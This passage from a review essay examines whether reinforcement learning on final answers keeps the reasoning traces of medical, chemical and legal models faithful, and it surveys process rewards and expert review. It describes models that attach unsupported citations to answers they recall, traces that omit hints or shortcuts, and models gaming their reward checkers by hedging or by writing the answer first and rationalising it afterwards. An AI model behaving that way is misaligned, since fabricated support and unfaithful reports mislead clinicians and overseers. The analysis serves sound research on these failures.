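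Narayanan and colleagues speculate that traces deteriorate most on tasks where reasoning helps least. Their model did better on most tasks than a version they trained without traces. The gains were large for proposing molecules with a given formula or functional group, modest for translating names, and absent or unclear for changing solubility and completing a partial structure. Solubility fits their suggestion well, name translation fits it partly, and structure completion doesn't fit it because it wasn't among the tasks where traces deteriorated most.

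### A medical model that neglected its sources

Evidence for the strong conclusion comes from a medical model that searches for documents before it answers. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) built this model from the general model Qwen2.5-7B. It can search clinical guidelines and drug information, a database of medical relationships, and research abstracts. After one or more searches, it writes a summary of the evidence with numbered citations, then an answer.

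The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 38,000 examples, filtered for correct answers and for claims that the cited documents supported. They then trained several versions by reinforcement learning, including one rewarded only for correct answers.

| | After fine-tuning | After final-answer training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of four question sets | 69.6% | 74.6% |
| Claims without a citation or not supported by it | 16.5% | 31.8% |
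| Coverage of evidence chosen by physicians (0–100) | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| Accuracy in open-ended consultations (0–100) | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| Safety in open-ended consultations (0–100) | 50.5 | 51.3 |

The model answered more questions correctly but supported its claims less well. Its advice in consultations became more accurate, but the small gain in safety could be due to chance. The score for supported claims fell gradually throughout training as accuracy rose, which is hard to explain as a leftover effect of fine-tuning.

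Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortcut: the model can recall an answer from earlier training and attach a citation, which is easier than drawing the answer from the documents. To illustrate the danger, they describe an agent that recommends the right heart drug but reports a 38% reduction in events when the cited trial found 14%. A physician who believed the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely.

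One experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, the model trained on final answers lost five percentage points of accuracy, while a version also rewarded for supported claims lost 17 points. The first model therefore depended less on its sources. Confirming that final-answer training reduced this dependence would also require the result for the fine-tuned model.

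The 31.8% includes true statements that lack a citation, so it is not strictly a rate of fabrication. A model with no incentive to cite may simply cite less often. The figure covers only the evidence summary, not the reasoning between searches, and it combines right and wrong answers. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, but its verdicts agreed well with a check by physicians (kappa = 0.82).

The increase seems robust, since the figures are averages over three runs and Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model. In another version, they also rewarded relevant searches and penalised excessive ones, but gave no credit for supported claims. That version's rate was 28.5%, so rewarding better searches did little to make the model use the search results.

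GPT-5.5 also rated the responses on five qualities. After final-answer training, the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82 out of 5, but ratings for correctness and consistency rose, and the average across all five qualities rose from 3.42 to 3.65. Readers would have missed the problem if they had seen only an overall score.

The model trained to extract trial results had no comparable shortcut, which may be why its traces contained fewer fabrications after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. It was very unlikely to have memorized how many patients in a particular trial had an adverse event, whereas a medical model may well be able to answer an examination question from memory before it searches.

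### Forty puzzles

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the role of the task more systematically. They used small general models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, and 40 kinds of problem that a program can check, such as sorting words, rotating a grid of numbers or finding a point in a triangle. For each kind, they trained a separate copy of the model on 20,000 examples, using GRPO and rewarding only the answer.

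The researchers measured two properties before and after training. The first, causal importance, is a perturbation test. They cut the trace off after k tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability p_k that it gave to its original answer. They compared this with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens, and averaged the difference over all the cuts:

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

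JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% throughout the trace, causal importance is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second, causal importance is about 0.27, using base-2 logarithms.

The second property, sufficiency, is whether another model can recover the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace scored 1 if both attempts produced the same answer and 0 otherwise.

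Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound, because a trace full of false steps can determine the model's answer and lead another model to the same answer.

#### Where the traces improved

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Sufficiency fell on 17. These nearly even splits show that better answers don't guarantee better traces, but they don't show that final-answer rewards usually make traces worse.

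Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (rank correlation 0.57) but had no clear relationship with causal importance (0.17). Tasks with high scores before training tended to have high scores afterwards, so reinforcement learning partly preserved the model's existing behavior.

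In the geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection. When it had to transform a grid of numbers, its answers improved but its traces shrank to vague plans that skipped the intermediate grids. The most extreme example came from a different model, Llama 3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its whole trace was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

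#### Training without a trace

Yu and colleagues also trained the model on the same tasks with instructions to answer directly. This control tests the argument's second premise, that the model can reach the answer without the trace.

On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average about five percentage points less accurate than those trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one ended at 0.15 or above, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. The traces thus tended to become empty or irrelevant on tasks where reasoning did not improve accuracy, and to remain useful where it did.

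Difficult mathematics fell into the second group. On the hardest level of a standard collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The 45-point gain in accuracy is below the 50-point threshold for the puzzles, so that threshold isn't a general rule.

These results may not carry over fully to professional models. A model trained on 20,000 examples of one puzzle has an unusually good opportunity to learn a shortcut. Yu and colleagues also began training with reinforcement learning, whereas ether0, Chem-R and Unilaw-R1 first learned from example traces. When Yu and colleagues added this step, both measures improved. Larger models may also differ. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, sufficiency generally rose, although causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks.

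### Whether traces admit to using a hint

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) examined another property, whether a general model's trace acknowledges a hint that influenced its answer. Final-answer training made these acknowledgements more common at first, but the improvement levelled off while most traces still didn't mention the hint. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such training doesn't ensure faithful traces.

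Final-answer training made the traces more faithful at first, which counts against the strong conclusion. The later plateau fits the weak conclusion, because once a model has learned to use its trace to solve problems, it earns no additional reward for admitting that it followed a hint.

### The tasks most at risk

The weak conclusion, that final-answer rewards leave flaws in place when those flaws don't affect the answer, has good support across chemistry, medicine and puzzles. The strong conclusion, that these rewards cause flaws, is too broad, since the same kind of training left Chem-R's fabrication rate almost unchanged and improved traces in difficult mathematics. It is well supported for MedAgent-R1's citations and, if unreadable text counts as a flaw, for some of ether0's tasks.

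Traces are most reliable when the model has to produce intermediate results that it can't recall or guess, as in a long calculation or when extracting numbers from an unfamiliar document. The reward then penalises many of the errors a reviewer would look for, but it can still fail to penalise false remarks that the calculation doesn't use.

Multiple-choice questions and familiar diagnoses carry more risk of flawed reasoning, because a model can often recognise the answer, and a final-answer reward then provides little check on the trace. Xu and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between answering medical questions directly and reasoning first. A developer can test for this problem by training a second copy of the model to answer directly, as Yu and colleagues did. If the second copy performs as well as the first, the first model's right answers are weak evidence that its reasoning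 is sound.

The risk is greatest when a model must cite sources to justify an answer it may already know. MedAgent-R1 is the only direct test of this among the domain models, but legal examination questions have the same structure. A model can remember that an option is correct and then cite an article that doesn't support it.

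## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Developers can score a model's reasoning as well as its answer to stop it from attaching unsupported citations to answers it can already produce. These process rewards have sharply reduced the errors that their checkers can detect, such as invented functional groups in Chem-R's traces and unsupported claims in MedAgent-R1's. It is much less certain whether they also improve reasoning in ways the checkers don't measure, because practising experts have reviewed few of the resulting traces.

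The idea comes from work on mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on the process with feedback on the outcome for mathematical word problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues studied reward models that score the individual steps of a solution. Training such a model requires expensive annotation, as Tziakouri and Menolascina point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025). Developers of medical and chemical models have therefore mostly used cheaper checks, including formatting rules, chemistry software, other language models and comparisons with text that experts had already written.

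### Adding a score for the reasoning

The simplest design adds the two scores:

R = answer score + λ × reasoning score

The weight λ determines how much the reasoning counts. Unilaw-R1's legal-validity score worked this way. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, trained a medical model with 3 billion parameters on a version with three parts:

R = 10 × accuracy + structure + 0.5 × consistency

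A response earns 1 point for structure if it separates its conclusion from its analysis and the analysis has an intuitive part and an analytical part. It earns another 0.5 points if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency score penalises irrelevant text, such as a switch to another language.

These rules check whether the trace has the right parts, but not whether its statements are true. If a trace about the man with aortic dissection included a made-up finding of a widened mediastinum in its analysis and cited it in the conclusion, it would still earn the full 1.5 points for structure.

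Gu and colleagues compared this reward with one for accuracy and general format alone. Both versions first learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5, counted unsupported or fabricated claims in the responses. The table shows the average number per response.

| Question set | Untrained model | Accuracy and format reward | Clinical-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
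| MedMCQA | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Clinical-R1 was also more accurate than the version without the structure reward, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Its traces contained slightly fewer fabrications than that version's, but more than the untrained model's. Length complicates the comparison, since a longer response has more room for both errors and good points. Clinical-R1 cited more patient findings (5.8 against 4.7 per response on MedQA), which may partly reflect its longer responses. The structure probably makes the traces easier to follow and therefore more plausible, but the evidence that it makes them sounder is weak.

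*OralGPT-Omni* describes a variant for a dental model that reads images. Hao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *OralGPT-Omni*, add a reasoning score only if the answer earns some credit:

R = α × answer + β × [answer > 0] × trace + γ × format

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the model can't earn reasoning points for a persuasive argument with a completely wrong answer. The three weights add up to 1. GPT-5-nano, a small general model, scores the answer and the trace, including the trace's factual soundness and logical coherence. It can in principle penalise a false statement about a tooth, but only if it detects the error.

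### Withholding the reward for the answer

Another design rewards a correct answer only if the trace passes a check. Li and colleagues trained the released Chem-R further in this way and called the result Chem-R-Faithful. Its reward is

R = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × g × answer + 0.4 × (1 − h/100) + 0.2 × v

Here g is 1 if their software finds no fabricated claim in the trace and 0 if it finds one. h is a combined score, from 0 to 100, for errors in the trace and the answer. The last term, v, ranges from 0 to 2 and rewards the model for naming up to five different functional groups that are present, so that it can't avoid errors by naming none.

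A trace that names five genuine groups and ends with exactly the right molecule gets a reward of 1.30. In the task of turning a description into a molecule, also naming one group that doesn't exist lowers the reward to about 0.82. Most of that loss comes from g, which cancels the 0.4 for the correct answer.

After this training, the share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Depending on the group of tasks, 84% to 91% of traces had no detected fabrication. Li and colleagues ran the training only once, on one model, but the drop is far too large to dismiss as a small fluctuation.

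The share of traces containing the complete answer also rose, from 14% to 22%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to commit to a structure early so that its later claims would match it. Their software usually accepts functional groups found in the model's own answer, so a model could pass by writing down a molecule first and then describing it. The description would then be a post-hoc rationale.

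Perturbation tests give some support to this concern. Inserting wrong group names turned only 1.8% of Chem-R-Faithful's correct answers wrong, down from 5.7% for Chem-R, while inserting wrong drafted structures did so for 31.9%, up from 11.4%. The retrained model's statements about functional groups were much better grounded, but its answers depended on them even less than before. Its answers depended more on the drafts, and not only because some drafts contained finished answers, since replacing partial drafts still turned 34.6% of the answers wrong.

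#### Supported claims in MedAgent-R1

For MedAgent-R1, which searches medical sources before it answers, Chen and colleagues used a similar condition:

R = g × a + 0.5 × f + 0.2 × q − 0.1 × s

The answer score a is 1 or 0. A small language model scores each claim from 0 to 1, estimating how strongly the cited documents support it. If every claim scores above 0.7, f is the average of those scores. If any claim scores 0.7 or lower, or has no citation, f is −0.5 and g is 0, so the model gets no credit for a correct answer. The last two terms reward relevant searches (q) and penalise making many searches (s).

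Leaving aside the search terms in the reward, a correct answer whose claims have an average support of 0.9 earns 1.45, but the same answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25. A wrong answer with fully supported claims can earn 0.45, more than the correct answer with one unsupported claim.

Accuracy was 75.1% when training rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer, compared with 74.6% after training on answers alone. The share of claims without adequate support fell from 31.8% to 4.7%, and coverage of the evidence that physicians considered important rose from 58.7 to 82.6 out of 100. The rise in coverage suggests that the model didn't pass the check for adequate support merely by making fewer claims, which should have lowered coverage.

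Chen and colleagues also tested whether withholding the answer reward was necessary. When they kept f in the sum but removed g, 12.8% of claims lacked support. When they removed both, 28.5% did. Adding a reasoning score accounted for most of the reduction in unsupported claims, but making the answer reward conditional on that score cut the remainder by more than half.

In the case of the heart drug with the overstated benefit, the version trained on answers alone cited the trial without retrieving it and misreported a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths as a reduction in all major cardiovascular events. The fully rewarded version recommended the same treatment, but it retrieved the trial report and gave the 38% as the reduction in cardiovascular deaths, which a physician could check against the report.

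The judge can check only whether a document supports a claim, not whether the document is the right one for this patient or whether the summary includes every important warning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats, and that it enforces grounding but not faithfulness.

The test with irrelevant documents provides some evidence on faithfulness. With these documents, the model lost 8.4 percentage points of accuracy before reinforcement learning, about 5 after training on answers alone, and 17 after training with the full reward. This suggests that training on answers alone made the model less dependent on its sources, while the full reward made it more dependent. The exact sizes of these losses are doubtful because the accuracies given for normal documents match the averages for the full question sets, although the test supposedly covered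 only 800 questions.

Greater dependence on the documents also has a drawback. When the documents were irrelevant, the fully rewarded model answered 58.5% of questions correctly, compared with 69.4% for the model trained on answers alone. In some of the missed questions, the model may have reported insufficient evidence, as the instructions required, and a physician might prefer that to a confident guess. If it gave wrong answers instead, a failed search would do more harm to the model that uses its sources.

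### Scoring each step

A single score for a long trace doesn't show which part was good. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, score each step separately and add the result to the advantage for the answer:

A_k = A_answer + 0.05 × A_step,k

The first term is the same for the whole response. The second measures how much better step k meets the relevant criteria than other steps written in a similar situation.

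The criteria follow five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. Clinicians helped design 26 initial criteria. The researchers then used 300 traces to find criteria that overlapped, rarely applied or almost always gave the same result. A language model merged or rewrote some of these, and 15 criteria remained after a medical expert's final edits. During training, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judges each step. For example, it checks whether the model being trained searches for relevant evidence and whether that model reviews its decision in the final step.

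The weight of 0.05 is small, but when all responses to a question are right, the step scores provide the only reward signal.

Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of the general model Qwen3. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions.

| Reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Answer and one score for the whole trace | 41.5% | 56.8% |
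| Answer and a score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Scoring the whole trace hardly helped. The researchers explain that this kind of scoring gives an early search credit or blame for what the model does later. When the models had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, the advantage of step scores shrank to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. These smaller gains may be more typical, since developers of domain models usually begin with example traces.

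The traces also met more of the criteria than those from the untrained model. For the larger model, the score for acquiring evidence rose from 30.2 to 53.9 out of 100, and the score for applying it rose from 23.3 to 41.4. The score for assessing the decision reached only 19.1. These comparisons don't include the version trained on answers alone, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding the steps.

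When Zhang and colleagues removed one of the last four stages from the reward, the score for that stage fell by 8 to 9 points. The model had evidently learned the specific behaviours that the judge rewarded. A trace that shows careful searching and weighing of sources is likely to be more useful to a physician, but it can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

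### Comparing the trace with expert reasoning

If experts have already explained the correct answer, a program can compare their explanation with the model's. Tziakouri and Menolascina did this for decisions about medical imaging. The American College of Radiology publishes criteria that rate a scan as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate for a given condition, and give reasons for each rating. The researchers had a language model, with human oversight, condense the reasons for about 1,800 of these ratings into short statements.

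Their model, MedReason-Embed, has 8 billion parameters. Apart from a score for format, its reward is

R = c × (1/N) × Σ max similarity(expert sentence i, model sentence j)

where c is 1 for a correct rating and 0 for a wrong one, and N is the number of expert sentences. For each of these, the program finds the most similar sentence in the trace. It represents sentences as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and measures how closely the lists align. If two expert sentences have best matches of 0.9 and 0.7, a correct answer earns 0.8.

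Like the checklist score that Zhou and colleagues used, this reward does not penalize invented findings. It can also give a high score to a sentence that uses the expert's terms but reverses the logic. Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that the method may overlook logical errors and clinical nuances. The reward is also zero for every wrong rating, even when the trace weighs the evidence well.

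The researchers report an improvement of 18 percentage points in macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three ratings equal weight. Most of the gain came from giving the model medical evidence to read. With the evidence but only an answer and format reward, the score rose from 33.5% to 45.6%, and adding the similarity reward raised it to 51.6%. The reasoning also became slightly more like the experts', with a language model's similarity rating rising from 7.28 to 7.67 out of 10. These results support a modest gain in accuracy and in coverage of the expected reasons. However, a trace that resembles a radiologist's explanation will also seem more plausible to a radiologist, whether or not the model used those reasons.

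### Who reviewed the finished traces

Experts helped to develop several of these rewards, but that doesn't tell us what they would think of the traces.

| Model | Judge during training | Main judge of the finished traces | Experts' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-R1 | Formatting rules | Two language models | No expert review reported |
| Chem-R-Faithful | Structure-checking software | The same software | One author checked whether the software had read claims correctly |
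| MedAgent-R1 | Small language model | GPT-5.5 | Three physicians rated responses |
| FaithMed | Language model with clinical criteria | The same criteria | Clinicians helped design the criteria and annotated selected examples |
| MedReason-Embed | Similarity to expert text | Language model and overlap of medical terms | Experts wrote the original guidelines |

For OralGPT-Omni, two dentists rated 300 of the reasoning examples used in training, which another language model had helped write. Their approval applies to those examples, not to the reasoning the model produced after reinforcement learning. A radiologist separately assessed the clinical validity of three models.

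FaithMed's annotated examples compare good responses from the trained model with poor ones from the untrained model. In one example, the trained model cites a passage that links rings in the cornea to copper deposits in Wilson disease, while the untrained model cites a list of alternative diagnoses as evidence that lead is the cause. Zhang and colleagues chose the responses because they were good or poor, so the examples can't show how often each model reasons well or badly.

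The best expert evidence is for MedAgent-R1. Three physicians rated responses to 200 questions without knowing which version had written them. On average, they rated the use of evidence 4.32 out of 5 for the version trained with the full reward and 2.87 for the version rewarded for answers alone. The same physicians had written the lists of evidence used to measure coverage, so they weren't fully independent of the project. In a separate check of 300 cited claims, two physicians found 5.2% unsupported for the full-reward version and 29.9% for the answer-only version. Chen and colleagues had deliberately included more claims that looked fabricated, so these percentages support a difference between the versions but aren't reliable estimates of the overall rates.

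The reported gain in safety is less certain. On 1,000 simulated patient consultations from HealthBench, the score rose from 51.3 to 64.5 out of 100, but GPT-5.5, not physicians, gave these scores. Chen and colleagues cite their own five-part rubric for this scoring, but the printed version covers correctness, relevance, factual support, consistency and overclaiming, and has no separate item for safety. The physicians who rated the 200 responses also judged whether the advice could cause harm, but the reported comparison covers only their ratings for the use of evidence.

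### Writing what the checker accepts

A model trained against a checker learns whatever earns a high score, which may include habits that the developers didn't intend. The early answers in Chem-R-Faithful's traces may reflect one such habit. Another appeared when Chen and colleagues doubled the weight of the support score and the model began to hedge. Cautious statements are easier to support than precise ones, but they are often less useful. Coverage of the evidence rose from 82.6 to 86.2, while accuracy fell by about a point.

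Errors that a checker misses can also survive training. In a test on 200 pairs of documents and claims, MedAgent-R1's training judge caught 84% of unsupported claims, so the model would have received no penalty for the other 16%. The judge also flagged some supported claims, which made up about one in eight of those it flagged. Under this reward, one such mistake cancels the credit for a correct answer, so the model may learn to stay close to the wording of its sources and avoid reasonable inferences. For example, a document may advise against a drug when kidney function is below 30, and a physician can infer that a patient whose kidney function is 72 needs no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences in disputed cases, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

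Chen and colleagues looked for several kinds of gaming. The fully rewarded model named slightly more medical entities per sentence than the one trained on answers alone (2.3 against 2.1), which is evidence that it wasn't gaming the reward with vague wording at the chosen weight. It copied only a little more from its sources than it did before reinforcement learning. The low rate of unsupported claims was based on judgements by GPT-5.5, which had no role in the training reward, and physicians largely agreed with those judgements. A model that had only learned to exploit the training judge's errors would probably have done worse.

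Chem-R-Faithful has not had a comparable test. The software that measured the 4.3% rate of fabricated claims also set the reward, so training could have shifted some false statements into wording or topics that the software doesn't check. There is no evidence that this happened, but a lower rate measured by the same software can't rule it out.

### What a fair test would need

Researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same questions for the same length of time, one with a final-answer reward and one with the process reward. They should repeat the training, since a single run may be unusual.

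Practising experts would then read both copies' traces for the same cases without knowing which copy produced them. The traces would need the same layout, because headings such as Clinical-R1's would reveal how a copy was trained. The experts should mark false statements, missing evidence and faulty inferences, and the researchers should report these findings separately for right and wrong answers. Otherwise, a process reward could seem to improve reasoning only because it led to more right answers.

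A checker not used in training should assess a larger sample. For Chem-R-Faithful, it could test ring counts and molecular scaffolds, as Guo and colleagues did with general models. If the model's scores improve a lot on the training software but only a little on the new checker, the model has probably learned to score well on the software more than to describe molecules correctly.

Perturbation tests would show whether the answers depend on the improved reasoning. In medicine, researchers could replace a cited trial result with one that supports a different treatment and check whether the recommendation changes. Chen and colleagues replaced all the documents with irrelevant ones, which shows that the model uses its sources in general, but not that it used the particular claim a physician is reading.

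## What flawed reasoning means for trusting the answers

Developers rarely test whether a model used a particular claim in its trace to reach its answer, so most professionals have to decide for themselves how much a bad trace should count against an answer. That depends on whether they trust the model for its explanations or only for its answers. A false statement about a molecule makes Chem-R's trace a worse explanation but barely changes the odds that the answer is right.

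### Answers, explanations and warnings

A physician who relies on a model's answers needs to know how often it is right about patients like hers. She can learn this from a study that compares the model's diagnoses with confirmed ones, even if nobody reads the traces.

A clinician who relies on the trace as an explanation assumes that the stated reasons led to the diagnosis. She needs perturbation tests to support this assumption, because neither accuracy figures nor her own reading of the trace can do so.

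A reviewer may also use the trace to catch wrong answers by treating a false or missing step as a warning. This can work even if the trace isn't faithful, because a model's misunderstanding of a case may show up in both the trace and the answer without either causing the other. But it works only if flaws are more common in traces with wrong answers than in traces with right ones.

Training can improve a model's answers while making its explanations worse. After final-answer training, MedAgent-R1's answers became more accurate but its citations became less reliable, so a hospital could reasonably have trusted the answers more and the explanations less.

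### What a flagged trace reveals

The figures that Li and colleagues report for Chem-R show how weak a warning can be. When the model turned descriptions into molecules, 35% of its responses contained a fabrication, including 13% that were exactly right. Another 28% were right and had a clean trace. This gives:

right answers among flagged responses = 13 / 35 ≈ 37%

right answers among clean responses = 28 / 65 ≈ 43%

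Chem-R was right 41% of the time overall, and finding a fabrication in a response should lower a chemist's confidence in its answer by only about four percentage points, to about 37%. Rejecting every response flagged for fabrication would discard nearly a third of the right answers and keep 63% of the wrong ones.

Counting the false claims wouldn't help much either, since the average fabrication score was 6.4 for right answers and 6.8 for wrong ones. On another set of tasks, which included adding or replacing part of a molecule, Chem-R was slightly more accurate when its trace contained a fabrication.

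A chemist without the reference molecule might do a little better than the software, because she would also object to groups that appear only in the reference, and she would raise these extra objections only when the answer was wrong.

For any model, the value of a flaw as a warning depends on a ratio:

odds of a right answer after finding a flaw = odds before × (flaw rate behind right answers / flaw rate behind wrong answers)

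Chem-R's flaw rates were about 31% and 37%, a ratio of 0.84. A ratio of 1 would make the flaw worthless as a warning.

The ratio may well be lower in medicine. Chem-R's false sentences about functional groups were mostly side remarks that its answers didn't depend on. Clinicians most consistently reported that models failed to account for important findings. This is a flaw in the step from evidence to conclusion, so it is more likely to accompany a wrong diagnosis.

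There is little data to test this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, an older general model, diagnosed 20 radiology cases with step-by-step explanations. It got four wrong, and all four explanations were wrong too. This result may overstate how well flawed explanations warn of wrong answers, because someone who knows the right diagnosis will rarely call an argument for a different one correct. A physician who doesn't know it yet could find the same argument convincing.

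Even when flawed reasoning is a much better warning of a wrong answer, the answer may still be right. In the earlier example of a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, nine of the 15 unsound traces led to right answers. Finding a flaw in that example lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 60%, which is enough reason for a physician to look at the case again but not to reject the diagnosis outright.

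### Whether accuracy is enough

London (2019) and Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that validated accuracy can justify relying on a medical system without an explanation of its outputs. Medicine has long accepted drugs on a similar basis, and physicians prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) add that explanation methods are limited, since their explanations may themselves be wrong and so give a physician little protection. These works predate today's reasoning models, but the evidence that traces contain false reasoning, and reasoning the model did not use, fits their argument.

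Some comparisons between physicians and models also fit it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, including those it assisted. If a model is more accurate than its users, they lose correct diagnoses whenever they reject a right answer because of a bad explanation.

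Most accuracy figures for these models come from examination questions or written cases, whereas drug trials validate a drug on patients like those who will take it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the standard for drugs. It tested AMIE, a Google system built on general Gemini models without medical fine-tuning. AMIE interviewed patients by text before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic.

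Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians determined the final diagnoses of 98 patients from their records. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its full list of up to seven suggestions included it in 90%. The 56% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because the sample was so small. The study also excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints, so its results don't justify relying on AMIE for those patients.

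### When bad reasons matter anyway

Accuracy figures describe only the cases in a test, so a model's reasoning matters most when a new case differs from them. In the odometer example, the trace applied a 90-day limit instead of one year. A model that reasons this way will appear accurate if every buyer in the test cancels within 90 days, but it will be wrong about a buyer who cancels after 90 days but within the year. A lawyer could predict that failure from the trace but not from the test score.

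The lawyer's prediction holds only if the model used the rule it cited. Chem-R's answers seldom depended on its statements about functional groups, so one false statement about nitrogen gives little reason to expect a mistake on the next molecule. The lawyer can check whether her model used the rule by moving the cancellation to six months and asking again a few times. If the model consistently denies the buyer's claim, it has probably applied the wrong provision.

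False reasons in a trace can also do harm when the model never used them, because the professional may rely on them. For example, a trace with a correct diagnosis might include an invented normal kidney test, which could lead the physician to choose a dose that is too high for the patient. The model's diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure whether the kidney test is real. Developers could prevent this error by hiding the trace, but physicians couldn't then review the stated basis of the diagnosis, and in the United States the software might no longer meet the FDA's condition for exclusion from device regulation.

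### The trace as a report to check

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy insight into how a model works. They still support using it for communication and monitoring. Developers who present it as an explanation should test its faithfulness and publish the results. Until developers do, a user can treat the trace as a set of claims that may be true or false, and check the ones that matter to her decision.

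Barez and colleagues describe three kinds of failure, which differ in how a user could detect them:

- A hint or the order of the options determines the answer, but the trace gives other reasons. They call such a trace actively misleading. Finding the problem requires changing the prompt and running the model again.
- The model makes a mistake and corrects it without comment. In their example, a trace gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13. A careful reader can find this on the page.
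- The model uses a shortcut that the trace leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of lookup table but described ordinary column addition. Only an examination of the model's internal computation can reveal this.

Reading a trace therefore protects an expert against only one of the three. Many developers rely on traces anyway. Among 1,000 recent papers on this kind of reasoning, Barez and colleagues counted 217 whose central claims depended on the traces being faithful, including 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 in law and finance. The counts are approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers.

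Users who treat a trace as a report can check it without knowing how the model works. A physician can compare a stated kidney result with the patient's record whether or not the model used that result. But this protects patients only if physicians have time to check and notice the errors, and the experiments on readers are not encouraging.

### What wrong advice does to readers

Wrong suggestions can mislead professionals even without a written argument. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes this effect worse.

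Advice from language models has a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians received six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three cases. After statistical adjustment, this group's reasoning scores across all six cases were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The gap appeared even though only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

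That trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't separate the effect of a wrong diagnosis from the effect of convincing reasons for it. *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026), from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, summarises a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues that comes closer to separating them. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions and rationales from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Better-rated rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, an uncommon growth, for a synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

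The researchers didn't assign good and bad rationales at random, so harder cases may explain part of this. More expert readers had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54).

Whether persuasive rationales do more good than harm depends on how often the model is right. Suppose readers reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones, and always find the right diagnosis when they reject a wrong suggestion. With the two odds ratios from Song's study, better rationales would lower the share of correct suggestions rejected to about 16% and raise the share of wrong ones accepted to about 42%. Readers would then benefit only if the model was right more than about 78% of the time. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, was right in 27%.

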